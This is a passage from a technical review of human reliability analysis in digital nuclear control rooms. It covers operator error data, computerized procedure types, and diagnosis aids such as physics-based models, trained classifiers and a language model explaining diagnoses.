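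Kim and colleagues also looked for execution errors caused by navigating to the wrong screen and found none. One reason is that HuREX doesn't count it as an error when an operator opens the wrong display, notices and goes back, because the plant isn't affected. Kim and colleagues also point out that these operators knew the system well, whereas many earlier experiments with soft controls used students, and that any APR1400 screen is one or two steps from the main one. A control room with deeper menus could produce different results.

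Navigation takes time and attention even when operators make no navigation errors. Choi and colleagues saw soft controls confuse several operators, particularly during continuous adjustments. They added 13 items to the HuREX data sheets for digital control rooms, including the number of screen changes needed to reach a control.

The next table, also from Park and colleagues, shows how often the operator or a colleague corrected an error during the recorded session. The analog recovery data contain one fewer response-planning error than the counts above.

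| Activity | Analog errors corrected | Digital errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 6 of 17 | 15 of 27 |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 | 0 of 1 |
| Response planning | 23 of 83 | 40 of 146 |
| Execution | 9 of 20 | 10 of 77 |

The difference in correction rates for information-gathering errors could easily be chance. The difference for execution errors is too large to attribute to chance, with nearly half corrected in the analog rooms and about one in eight in the digital room. Park and colleagues suggest that managing the interface makes errors harder to correct. Another possible cause, raised by Xing and Chang, is that operators find it harder to check a colleague's action on a soft control. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

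Both columns probably understate how many errors crews would eventually correct. Kim and colleagues note that most recordings lasted between 3 and 40 minutes, too short for a shift change or a later recheck of the procedure to reveal an error.

### The LingAo II reports

*Human Reliability Analysis for Digitized Nuclear Power Plants* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a different pattern at LingAo II, the first digital plant in China to use state-oriented procedures. Under these procedures, crews respond to the plant's physical condition instead of first identifying a particular accident. The researchers watched crews for about 50 hours in the control room and 600 hours in the simulator.

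The roughly 100 formal event reports reviewed first contained little about human factors. Over 400 short, diary-like reports were more informative. In these, operators described their own small mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, entering the wrong number or opening the wrong screen. HuREX leaves out such slips when they have no effect on the plant.

Zou and colleagues attribute 59% of errors to commission and 21% to omission, and conclude that commission has become much more important in digital control rooms. The Korean data don't support this as a general rule. Commission accounted for 36% of errors in analog rooms and 37% in digital ones, although HuREX's broad definition of commission includes checking the wrong alarm. The reporting method may explain much of the disagreement, since an operator can describe a wrong click but may never notice a forgotten step.

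The project also identified 39 types of human error, 18 of which concern managing the interface. However, the categories "human–machine interface" and "input error" together account for only 7% of the reported errors, while work practice alone accounts for 18.8%. The reports don't include the number of opportunities for each type of error, so they can't be used to calculate an HEP for any type.

One proposed new error is what Zou and colleagues call a "KB-slip" (knowledge-based slip), which occurs during an action that used to be automatic. Pressing a button on a panel takes little thought. On a workstation, the operator may have to work out where the control is and what state it is in, so a mistake is no longer just a slip of the hand.

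### Experiments at Halden and the NRC

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. *HRA Data on Basic Identification Tasks* (Massaiu, 2018) describes one in a US training simulator, where operators answered short questions about the state of the plant using either the analog panels or a digital overview on a 12-inch tablet. Each question should have taken less than 20 seconds, and operators could answer "don't know".

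Operators gave 17% more wrong answers with the tablet, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also answered "don't know" significantly more often and took longer. The type of question mattered more than the display. On the analog panels, questions that combined checking, recording and calculation produced six times as many errors as the other types.

The experiment is a fairly direct test of reading a display, but the operators presumably knew the panels much better than the tablet. It also left out the surrounding accident, so it provides little evidence about how a crew combines readings. The overall finding was that digital displays don't significantly increase error rates, though Bye called it preliminary.

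The NRC documents its own program, the Human Performance Test Facility, in the series RIL 2022-11. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) describes how the program developed. The first three experiments used novices, who are easier to recruit in large numbers. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) covers a fourth experiment, which tested formerly licensed operators on an analog simulator and a digital one.

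In that experiment, a former operator on the research team played the supervisor. Real crews can reach a good outcome in many ways, and a scripted supervisor keeps everyone to the same one, which makes workload and response times comparable. But scripting also removes a person who might have caught an error, so the results can't be used as a crew's HEP. The simulators differed in scope as well as displays, since the analog one was a full-scale replica of a whole control room and the digital one covered only part of the job.

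Volume 6 covers two later experiments, one that varied the level of automation and one that varied workload. In the first, participants worked through emergency procedures with software that either waited for their consent or acted unless they objected. Software that acted unless they objected made some responses faster but increased workload in some scenarios, particularly on simpler tasks. The term "digital" therefore covers at least two arrangements that affect operators differently.

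To supplement the Korean data, Idaho National Laboratory tested 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 students, each working alone, on simplified simulators. In start-up scenarios, Park and colleagues found that students' error probability was about four times as high on automated tasks as on manual ones, because many stopped watching the core temperature while the automation raised the reactor's power. This difference was significant only at the 90% confidence level. The increase among licensed operators was smaller and not significant. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may cancel the effect, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect.

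### Methods built for digital rooms

KAERI developed the EMBRACE method (Empirical Data-based Crew Reliability Assessment and Cognitive Error Analysis) to turn the HuREX counts into HEPs. Its treatment of recovery is simple. Every error counts as one opportunity for recovery, and

recovery failure probability = 1 − (errors corrected / errors made).

EMBRACE pools the tasks within each activity, since most individual task types have too few errors. For execution in the digital room, this gives 1 − 10/77 = 0.87. Combining it with the error rate for simple switching, the probability that an operator makes an error and nobody corrects it is

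0.0134 × 0.87 ≈ 0.012.

The older Cause-Based Decision Tree method multiplies the HEP by 0.1 if the operator has a chance to review the work. That would give 0.0013, about nine times lower than the result with 0.87. Park and colleagues conclude that such multipliers may need adjusting. Because the recordings were short, 0.87 is too pessimistic for an action with hours to spare, but it is probably closer to the truth than 0.1 for isolating a ruptured generator.

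Reviewers can trace EMBRACE's numbers back to counted errors, but its pooling assumes that a forgotten valve is as easy to notice as a badly controlled cooldown. In *Hybrid Variable Selection for Estimating Nominal HEPs and PIF Multipliers*, Kim, Park and Presley (2023) use full-scope simulator data to address the other half of the problem, which is estimating how context changes an HEP.

The LingAo II team built a method called MAPI, with separate models for monitoring, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. Bayesian and fuzzy networks represent assessment and planning, an event tree represents implementation, and a Markov chain represents monitoring. The Markov chain gives the probability that an operator will look at a particular item next, based on what they are looking at now. Zou et al. recorded 13,276 such shifts of attention. Procedures prompted 36% of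 them and the operators' colleagues 29%, while alarms and changing parameters prompted only 14%.

The reliability data for MAPI come from tests, statistics, expert judgment, older data and extrapolation. Zou and colleagues applied the method to 37 human failure events at LingAo II and got lower HEPs than an earlier SPAR-H analysis. They conclude that MAPI overcomes SPAR-H's excessive conservatism, but comparing the two methods can't establish this without an observed failure rate.

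A third method, by Jang and colleagues, focuses on soft controls. As described in the 2016 review by Porthin and colleagues, it breaks an operation into subtasks, such as selecting a screen and then a control, and accounts for how an error in one affects the next. Jang and colleagues had to calculate the final HEPs under three different assumptions about recovery. The Korean recovery data could now partly replace those assumptions.

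### What the comparisons support

The evidence is against the idea that digital control rooms generally increase errors. Licensed crews in the Korean digital room made fewer errors per task than crews in older rooms, and the Halden experiment found no significant increase in wrong answers. The later review *Effects of digitalization of nuclear power plant control rooms*, by Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling, also finds that neither kind of room is always better. It concludes that training, procedures and the type of task are important, and that the size of any effect on error rates needs more research.

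The same evidence can't show that digital equipment caused the Korean improvement, because the reactor, the crews and the procedures also changed. Crews in the digital room took an average of 8.2 minutes to get from the reactor trip to the end of the diagnostic procedure, compared with 5.8 minutes in an older analog database. Kim and colleagues attribute the delay to procedure software that makes operators click every completed instruction, which also made the crews' times more alike.

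The effects of training are especially hard to separate from those of the interface. Bye recalls that researchers on the Halden studies often couldn't trace a failure to one cause, and that training "trumped all", because crews can learn to work around a poor display. A new control room with intensively trained operators may look better than an old one because of the training, and that advantage will fade.

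The choice of simulator can affect measured error rates more than the change from analog to digital controls. On continuous adjustment tasks, licensed operators erred in 15 of 43 attempts on Idaho's simplest simulator, in 1 of 128 on a more realistic one, and in 29 of 556 on the full APR1400 simulator. All three simulators are digital, but the highest error rate is about 45 times the lowest. The Korean analog and digital totals differ by a factor of two.

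The intervals in the tables are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if each task were independent. The 44,568 digital tasks came from a limited number of training runs, and a crew that has misunderstood the accident may make several errors for the same reason.

The most usable result for an analyst is that error rates varied widely between tasks in the same room. In the Korean data, operators made errors about 300 times as often when setting a control to a value as when comparing a parameter with a limit. Multiplying every older HEP by one "digital" factor would miss most of that variation. Analysts would do better to take HEPs for reading and switching from the task tables and keep wide bounds on HEPs for other tasks.

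### Why "digital" says little about advice

The main digital features of the APR1400 control room are its soft controls, displays, alarm system and computerized procedures. The procedure software checks whether a step's logical conditions are met, which is a modest form of advice, but the operators still make the diagnosis. An average error rate for this room measures errors by people reading correct data from a screen and includes no cases in which a machine identified the wrong generator.

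Data on diagnosis are scarce even without an advisor. HuREX classifies only 12 of its tens of thousands of digital tasks as diagnosis, probably because crews mostly reach a diagnosis by following the procedure's branches, which fall under other headings. Crews made no errors in those 12 tasks. The interval for the HEP runs from 0.0002 to 0.145, which is wide enough to include both excellent and rather poor crew performance.

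The HEP that matters most for an AI advisor, the probability that a crew follows wrong advice, may be among the easier ones to measure. If crews follow wrong advice often, a small experiment will show it. For example, if researchers gave 30 crews a wrong diagnosis and nine isolated the wrong generator, the 90% interval for the HEP would be roughly 0.18 to 0.45, narrow enough to be useful in a PRA. Waiting for the advisor to err during ordinary training would take far longer.

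Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as an error. HuREX analysts identify errors by looking for departures from standards such as the procedure. Suppose a plant's procedure required the crew to isolate whichever generator the advisor indicated, and the advisor indicated the healthy one. A crew that isolated it would have followed the procedure, and an analyst applying the present rule might record no human error.

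## Computer-based procedures and automated procedure steps

HuREX analysts judge operators against the procedure. In a digital control room, that procedure may be software that reads the instruments, evaluates each step and sometimes operates equipment. This removes some opportunities for error and creates others. A simplified step from the tube-rupture procedure will serve as the example:

*If a steam generator's steam-line radiation is high or its water level rises unexpectedly, close that generator's main steam isolation valve.*

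The valve shuts the pipe that carries steam from the generator towards the turbine. As before, the tube has ruptured in generator B.

### Three types of procedure system

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) divides computer-based procedures into three types in its Standard 1786. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) lists what each type can do, and *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) gives the definitions from the standard's 2022 edition. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Human Factors Applications of Computerized Operating Procedure Systems* (2026) has replaced that edition.

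- **Type 1** displays the text on a screen, with links within and between procedures.
- **Type 2** also displays live plant data inside the step and evaluates the step's logic. It may link to soft controls on another system, but it can't issue commands.
- **Type 3** also has soft controls inside the procedure and can run a predefined sequence of steps when the operator orders it.

An adaptive procedure is a Type 3 system that changes how much it automates as conditions change, such as the state of the plant or the operators' workload. Applied to the example step, the four grades look like this:

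| Grade | What the software does | What the operator still does | Errors that become less likely | Errors that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Displays the step and may mark it as current | Reads the instruments, judges them, closes the valve | Losing one's place | Losing sight of the steps ahead; losing the procedure in a crash |
| Type 2 | Shows B's radiation and level, and "condition met" | Checks the evaluation, closes the valve on another display | Misreading a value; overlooking half of the condition | Accepting a wrong evaluation |
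| Type 3 | Closes the valve when ordered | Decides whether to start the sequence, watches it run | Selecting the wrong valve; leaving out an action | Starting the sequence for the wrong generator; not noticing that it stopped halfway |
| Adaptive | Closes the valve, or returns the step to the operator if something interferes | Takes over when the automation stops | Letting a sequence run on through a disturbance | Taking over without knowing what the automation has already done |

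None of the four prevents a crew from working through a procedure that doesn't fit the event. The more the software does, the less reason operators have to look at the rest of the plant, where they might notice the mismatch.

Type 1 procedures differ least from paper ones, and Fernandes and colleagues expect them to improve efficiency without much effect on safety. But Gertman and colleagues point out that operators using paper page ahead to see what is coming and write notes in the margin, which a screen may not allow. Crews may also stop reading steps aloud to each other.

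The IEEE definition limits automatic sequences in Type 3 to steps that need little oversight and that operators could perform by hand. One sentence of the procedure covers both deciding that generator B is the ruptured one and closing its valves, but only closing the valves could qualify; the decision should not.

Nordic plants already use automatic sequences to start and stop their turbines, typically with 50 to 70 sub-steps. Hurlen and colleagues, whose work Fernandes and colleagues summarize, interviewed and tested 19 participants in five control rooms. The operators described surprising behaviour when control passed from manual to automatic, and they had trouble deciding what to do when a sequence stopped partway. The plants also struggled to keep the automation current when the written procedures changed.

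### When the procedure is wrong

A Type 2 system evaluates the example step with the same instruments the crew would use. If B's radiation monitor has failed and the level isn't yet rising abnormally, the screen shows "condition not met". A crew using a paper procedure could reach the same conclusion, but someone would have to look at the monitor and might notice that the reading never changes.

In a 2018 study described by Fernandes and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues used a simulator of the AP1000 reactor to test how operators handled failures of its computerized procedure system. The system gave wrong step evaluations, lost the operators' place or failed entirely. The operators always checked the steps themselves, whatever the system showed, but sometimes still missed a wrong evaluation. When the place-keeping failed, some couldn't easily recall which step they had reached. Fernandes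 and colleagues think wrong evaluations are especially hard to detect when they match what the operator expects. An example would be a false "condition met" for generator A when A had already been leaking slightly for weeks.

Since the late 1990s, France's four N4 reactors have used a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Tasset and Labarthe judged it successful overall but found that operators tended to accept its recommendations when in doubt. They found the opposite problem in a 1998 incident at Civaux 1, where the operators wanted to take actions that the current procedure didn't require, and working outside the system slowed them down.

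Crews are often right to depart from a procedure. In a Halden study of complex emergencies by Massaiu and Holmgren, 67% of the crews' deliberate departures had positive consequences. A system that slows every departure would hinder more good decisions than bad ones, at least in emergencies like those.

HRA analysts can also miss a poor fit between procedure and event. *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs* (Bye, Julius and Boring, 2022) describes a scenario from the Halden experiment that combined a tube rupture with a steam-line break and failed radiation sensors. Every HRA team that didn't trace the crew's path through the actual procedure steps got the HEP wrong. One of these teams rated the procedures adequate because they were industry standard, but the steps were likely to delay the crew's entry into the tube-rupture procedure. A Type 2 system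 that evaluated each step perfectly would have caused the same delay.

### Adaptive procedures

Bisio and Bloch tested a simple adaptive system at Halden. It ran most of a normal operating procedure automatically and stopped when something in the plant interfered. Operators liked the automation for long routine sequences but tended to take back control in more critical ones.

At first, most operators followed along on a paper copy to check the system, then put the paper aside once the system had performed as expected. In a second round, operators learned the system as a group beforehand, and none used the paper copy. Fernandes, Bisio and colleagues interpret the difference as trust building faster. That may be so, but the paper was also the operators' independent check, and the second group had stopped using it before the observed run began.

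The first of two difficulties that Fernandes and colleagues identify for HRA is the size of the event tree. If the automation can hand back any of ten steps to the operator, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible divisions of work between operator and software. An analyst could start by assuming that the operator does everything and add only the handovers that matter, but someone has to identify those handovers. This is easier if the designers have written down the conditions that trigger them.

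The second difficulty is that nobody knows how much awareness operators lose, or how their workload changes, when they watch a step instead of performing it. An operator who has to isolate generator B after watching nine automatic steps is in a different context from one who performed all nine. No HRA method has data on that difference. Fernandes and colleagues favour adaptive procedures, but they call the expected benefit a working hypothesis.

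### Experiments on procedure type and degree of automation

Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*. They randomly assigned 27 people to one of the three types on Idaho's simplified simulator, Rancor. Twenty-five came from an internship programme and 19 had no experience of nuclear operations. Each participant started up the reactor and handled a loss of feedwater, with up to three trials of each.

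| Mean result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, both scenarios (10-point scale) | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Situation awareness score, both scenarios | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |
| Revenue earned during start-up | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
| Actions taken after loss of feedwater | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| Seconds to complete loss of feedwater | 540 | 535 | 493 |

Workload was significantly higher with Type 1 than with Type 2 or Type 3. Type 2 led to the fewest unwanted reactor shutdowns. During start-up, it also led to significantly better awareness than Type 3. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot" because it gives people the data and the logic but leaves them to operate the plant.

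The evidence for this is weaker than the significance tests imply. The start-up analysis has 30, 24 and 27 observations for groups of 10, 8 and 9 people, so it appears to count each person's three trials as independent results. The participants were novices, and Hall and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Their Type 3 system also had only limited control automation, so the experiment provides little evidence about long automatic sequences.

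Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (*Nuclear Technology*), divided operators' work into information-processing activities and states of knowledge, and used these to define levels of automation. They combined the levels into schemes for a whole task and compared people's performance under different schemes in a simulated steam generator control task. The results favoured more automation, with schemes D7 ("consensual operation") and D8 ("high automation") having the best combined effectiveness.

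Both results could be right. Controlling a steam generator is a continuous task with a clear target, which automation usually does well, while a start-up involves many separate decisions. Neither ranking provides an HEP, but together the two experiments weakly support automating the valve movements in the tube rupture and leaving the choice of generator to the crew. Gertman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from research in other industries, where failures of highly automated decision support did more harm than failures in gathering or analyzing information.

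### How HRA methods credit these procedures

Analysts traditionally ask, for each step in a procedure, what happens if the crew omits it. Fernandes and colleagues note that this becomes less useful when software handles the steps. They cite earlier work by Boring and colleagues that identifies other failures to analyze instead, including failures in switching to backup procedures, working with a degraded system and recovering from a wrong input, as well as not following the computerized procedure.

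Analysts still shouldn't set the probability of omission to zero. Omissions made up most of the execution errors in the Korean digital control room, even though its software evaluated procedure steps.

In extended CREAM, the analyst can credit a good procedure system through two performance conditions, the interface and the procedures. The best ratings for both multiply the probability of an observation or execution error by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the worst multiply it by 5 × 2 = 10. Neither condition affects the probability of an interpretation error, so the analyst can use them to credit Type 2 software for preventing misread values, but not to account for the risk that it leads the crew to a wrong conclusion.

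In IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC lists procedures, human-system interfaces and the transparency of systems to personnel as separate PIFs. A Type 2 procedure involves all three, so an unexplained "condition not met" could lead the analyst to lower the rating of each and count one weakness three times. Bye and colleagues warn that defining such factors without any overlap is extremely hard, and they leave the analyst to count each problem only once.

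The credit also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews using paper get the example step wrong 1% of the time. With Type 2 software, they get it wrong 0.1% of the time when the evaluation is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If w is the probability of a wrong evaluation,

HEP = (1 − w) × 0.001 + w × 0.5.

With w = 0.002, the HEP is about 0.002, a fifth of the HEP for paper procedures. The benefit disappears when w reaches about 0.018. An analyst who credits the software therefore needs an estimate of w for the accident being analyzed, since sensors fail more often in some accidents than in others.

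### Coupling between the procedure and the interface

Separate PIFs may also miss problems that arise only when a procedure and a display are used together. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating this combination as its own PIF. In one of the paper's cases, an operator thought the symbol "O" beside an isolation valve meant closed, when it meant open, and then carried out the wrong procedure step. In the tube rupture, a crew that made this mistake would leave generator B's valve open and move on.

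Their main data are 59 reportable events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025, including some from maintenance and testing. Two analysts labelled each event:

| | Procedure problem | No procedure problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interface problem | 19 | 3 |
| No interface problem | 27 | 10 |

A procedure problem was present in 86% of the events with an interface problem and 73% of those without one. The odds ratio is (19/3) / (27/10) = 2.35, which Xiao and colleagues' abstract describes as more than doubling the likelihood of a procedural deviation. The odds more than doubled, but the proportion rose by less than a fifth, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24). The abstract also gives the share of events with interface problems as 42.6%, but that figure covers only the less serious class of events. The share for all 59 events is 37.3%.

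Xiao and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict which events involved a procedure problem. The model was right 68% of the time, but predicting a procedure problem for every event would have been right 78% of the time. The model is therefore a poor basis for their subsequent ranking of interface faults by importance.

Six graduate students then performed 518 checks of plant parameters on a simulator, with traps such as nearly identical parameter codes. They made 22 errors (4.2%), six of them confusions between similar names or codes. The study compared the results with past events rather than with the same checks without traps, so it cannot show how many errors the traps caused.

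The events are still useful as examples of how real operators went wrong, and an analyst could look for similar mismatches before a new procedure system goes into use. But an analyst can't derive an HEP or a multiplier from them, because the data include no cases where operators coped with a confusing display.

### AutoGraph

One way to prevent such mismatches is to link each procedure step to its exact place on the screen. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *AutoGraph* for a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. They recorded where people clicked and built a knowledge graph by hand. Each node in the graph is a screen element with a name and position, and each link shows which element opens which.

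Given a step such as "check whether this pressure is 13.86 MPa", the software finds the parameter in the graph and follows the path to it, clicking through the menus as a person would. It also flags steps that need several clicks, since a one-line step can require a lot of searching. For the tube-rupture step, it would open the right display for generator B's valve every time, provided the graph was correct and the button was still in the same place.

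The results come from people and models in different proportions:

- **Speed.** The software was faster than six graduate students on 29 parameter checks in five scenarios (p < 0.001). This is a measurement of people, but of students reading values, with no accident to manage. The comparison didn't cover accuracy.
- **Error probability.** An HEP of 0.0082 for one of the checks came from IDHEAS-ECA, combined with a simulated operator that needed 37 seconds for the task. At that HEP, two errors would take about 244 attempts on average. The six students made two errors on this check, which the researchers chose for that reason, so the comparison is unfair to the model. It certainly doesn't validate it.
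- **Diagnosis.** Xiao and colleagues propose connecting AutoGraph to a fault classifier that had identified every initial event correctly in an earlier study. That result is from a model tested on simulator data from seven scenarios, without a crew.

### Where procedure logic ends and AI advice begins

Engineers can check a procedure system's logic against the written procedure. Lew and colleagues, for example, express procedure steps as true-or-false criteria that software can evaluate. The condition in the tube-rupture step has two parts, radiation and level, so there are four combinations of true and false. A tester can read the step to determine what the software should display for each combination, then check whether it does. The software can pass this test even if the procedure is wrong for the event or a sensor reading is wrong.

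No written rule determines the right recommendation from a trained model for a new set of readings. Tests on simulated accidents give the model's error rate for those accidents.

*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a design for procedure support on the HTR-PM simulator. A neural network reads 33 plant parameters, diagnoses the initial event and triggers the procedure workflow. A second component, built on AutoGraph, maps the procedure's steps to paths through the screens. An engineer can check this second component line by line against the procedure and the displays, but can only test the neural network on examples.

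Suppose a similar system in a pressurized water reactor misdiagnoses the rupture in generator B as a steam-line break. It opens the steam-line break procedure and evaluates every step correctly, so the crew sees a series of correct evaluations in the wrong procedure. A test of the step logic would find no fault, and an analyst who rated the procedure system on that logic alone would give it credit in an accident where it misled the crew.

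By the definition used here, the network is an AI advisor if the crew decides whether to open the procedure it selects. If the procedure opens and runs without that decision, the network is automation, and its errors belong both in the PRA, alongside equipment failures, and in the crew's context. According to the design's description, automatic diagnosis "eliminates human errors associated with manual fault diagnosis", but it replaces them with the network's errors, which the crew may not catch. The AutoGraph proposal is more cautious because an operator identifies the fault and decides to start the procedure before the software retrieves it.

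Software can select a procedure without being an AI advisor. If a system such as the N4's follows written rules about which procedure applies in each plant state, engineers can check its selections against those rules. A designer could add a similar check to a learned selector by having ordinary software test whether the plant meets the chosen procedure's written entry conditions.

That check would catch some wrong selections but also reject some right ones. In the Halden scenario with the masked radiation readings, a learned model might identify the tube rupture from other data while the written conditions still indicated something else. The crew would then have to decide whether to trust the model over the procedure, and the crew's training would favour the procedure.

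## Accident diagnosis support and its effect on diagnosis errors

A crew has to know what has gone wrong before it can open the right procedure. This is difficult even in upsets that haven't yet shut down the reactor, as Choi, Park and colleagues (2023) explain in *Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs*. The Korean APR1400 has about a hundred abnormal operating procedures for such upsets, many alarms can sound at once, and the same alarm can occur in several different faults.

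A diagnosis aid is an operator support system that identifies a fault from plant readings. Designers can write down rules or physical equations, train a classifier on simulated accidents, or have a language model explain another program's diagnosis. Any of these designs can mislead a crew, but only the classifier is an AI advisor in the strict sense, because the diagnosis in the other designs doesn't come from machine learning.

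### Rules and physical models

Programmers build a rule-based aid by writing down what an expert would conclude from particular readings. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020) applies answer set programming to data from Three Mile Island. In this method, software works out which conclusions are consistent with a set of facts and rules. An engineer can trace each conclusion to the rules behind it, but the software can't identify a fault that the rules leave out. A famous accident is also an easy test, because the programmers already know which valve stuck.

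Physical equations can replace many of these rules. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnosis program, which compares sensor readings with equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Each equation links several readings, and the difference between its two sides is called a residual. In a healthy plant, every residual is zero apart from noise. A fault makes some residuals non-zero, and PRO-AID looks for the fault that would produce exactly that pattern.

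Here is how it might work in a tube rupture, with invented numbers. Every second, 500 kg of steam leaves generator B and 490 kg of feedwater enters it, yet its water level is steady. The other 10 kg could be reactor coolant from a broken tube, or the feedwater meter could be reading too low. A second balance distinguishes the two:

| Balance | Tube rupture in B | B's feedwater meter reads 10 kg/s too low |
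|---|---|---|
| Water into and out of generator B | 10 kg/s unexplained | 10 kg/s unexplained |
| Water into and out of the reactor coolant system | 10 kg/s missing | Nothing missing |

PRO-AID can also calculate values that no instrument measures. These "virtual sensors" fill gaps in the equations, but each is only as reliable as the real sensors used to calculate it.

Dave and colleagues tested the method on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne. Staff added a false 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, once the program could rule out random noise, five residuals were non-zero, and together they identified that sensor as the faulty one.

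Argonne National Laboratory explains on its current web page that the user supplies a piping and instrumentation diagram, and the software assembles the equations from a library of components such as valves and pumps. The software then lists possible faults from most to least probable. If the software detects that a sensor has failed, it continues without that sensor.

The number of instruments is the main limit on diagnosis. Two faults that disturb the same residuals look identical, so a system with few instruments gets a vague diagnosis. A fault outside the component library could still disturb a residual, which would alert the operator that something was wrong, but the listed cause might be incorrect.

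*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) discusses a more specialized alternative for turbine controls. Its equations would include the faults that designers expect, which could make diagnosis faster and more exact. For unexpected faults, the designers would add general terms that might locate the problem but not identify its cause.

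### Classifiers trained on simulated accidents

To train a classifier, developers simulate many accidents, record the readings, and adjust the classifier until it assigns each recording the correct label. The classifier then scores new readings against those labels.

Choi and colleagues' prototype, AIDAA (Advisory, Intelligent Decision Aid for Abnormal operations), uses such scores to suggest procedures. The operator sees several candidates, each with a confidence level, the number of entry conditions that the plant meets, and a note if the procedure includes urgent actions. Clicking a candidate shows how much each reading contributed to the suggestion. Another display shows the estimated time left before the reactor shuts down and the predicted trends for the next two minutes and the next two hours.

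*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that gives more space to checking the diagnosis. The leading diagnosis appears in a yellow panel, and selecting it reveals the alternatives. The same screen shows which plant systems contributed most to the diagnosis and which of the procedure's entry conditions are met. Warnings about faulty instruments appear only when the software has detected a fault. If a radiation monitor fails and the software misses the failure, that part of the screen stays empty, and a busy operator could assume that the instruments are working.

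According to Cho and Lee, a classifier that does well in tests may fail in a plant because it can behave unpredictably in accidents outside its training data, faulty instruments can distort its results, and a real plant doesn't behave exactly like the simulator.

The mix of events in the training data can also make the confidence level misleading. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of small tube ruptures and radiation monitor faults, which can look alike at first. At the plant, monitor faults are 50 times as common. When the classifier scores a tube rupture at 0.91, the true probability is

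0.91 / (0.91 + 0.09 × 50) ≈ 0.17.

The 0.91 was well calibrated on the simulator. Developers can correct it if they know how common each event is, but real accidents are so rare that their frequencies are rough estimates.

Accidents that the model has never seen are harder to deal with. A basic classifier divides its confidence among the accidents it has learned, so it can confidently mislabel a new accident as a familiar one. AIDAA includes an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training data and tends to reproduce unfamiliar readings poorly, so a large mismatch between its input and output can serve as a warning. If no procedure fits, the operator can turn to another display, which highlights the affected system and suggests recovery actions. A second learned model generates these suggestions, so the operator has to check them too, but without a procedure to compare them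 with.

### Language models that explain a diagnosis

Dave and colleagues connected PRO-AID to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. PRO-AID makes the diagnosis, and GPT-4 uses the results, along with lists of the sensors, possible faults and residuals, to answer the operator's questions in ordinary language. A separate program selects the data for each answer, which makes GPT-4 less likely to invent information. The selection was also necessary because GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text, far less than current models can.

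The published answers are fluent, but some of the explanations are incomplete or inconsistent. GPT-4 named the right sensor and listed the readings behind each residual. When the researchers asked why it had excluded the other faults, it answered that they would have produced different patterns but did not describe the differences. Its list of excluded faults ran from F1 to F9 but left out F5. It also described a healthy sensor's readings as becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally.

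In this design, PRO-AID might diagnose the wrong fault, which the language model would then explain persuasively, or the language model might explain a correct diagnosis incorrectly. Bye notes that a language model may hallucinate, while a conventional machine-learning model can be made to give the same output for the same input, so engineers can treat it more like ordinary software. This repeatability makes errors easier to find in testing but doesn't reduce how often they occur.

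The earlier accident with the failed monitor is a good way to compare the designs. Generator A has an old, tiny leak, a tube has ruptured in B, and B's radiation monitor is stuck at its normal value. These are expectations based on how each design works, not test results:

| Design | Likely output |
|---|---|
| Rule based on steam-line radiation | Generator A, or no diagnosis if A's reading is below the limit |
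| Physical model | Possibly generator B, because the water balance doesn't use the radiation monitor; less reliable if the equations don't fit the rapid changes after shutdown |
| Classifier | Generator A, if every simulated rupture in the training data had a working monitor |
| Language model explaining another program | An explanation for whichever generator the other program named |

### Trials with correct advice

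The clearest reports that diagnosis aids reduce errors come from two experiments on choosing abnormal operating procedures. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) summarizes one of them, apparently a 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues. The participants were 32 graduate students whose backgrounds were similar to new operators'. They trained and passed qualification tests before the experiment. With the aid, they made fewer wrong decisions and had a lower mental workload, and they preferred using it.

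The other experiment, reported in *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, compared operators' usual method of diagnosing faults with one that included an expert system. The system quickly suggested likely procedures, which made diagnosis easier and reduced errors.

Both findings are plausible because picking from a shortlist takes less work than searching a hundred procedures, but the benefit depends on the shortlist including the right procedure. An analyst would need the number of errors and attempts, with and without the aid, to estimate an HEP from these findings.

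In two studies, Ulrich and colleagues worked with three crews of licensed operators from one US plant on a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. The support system combined fault diagnosis with alarm displays and a computer-based procedure.

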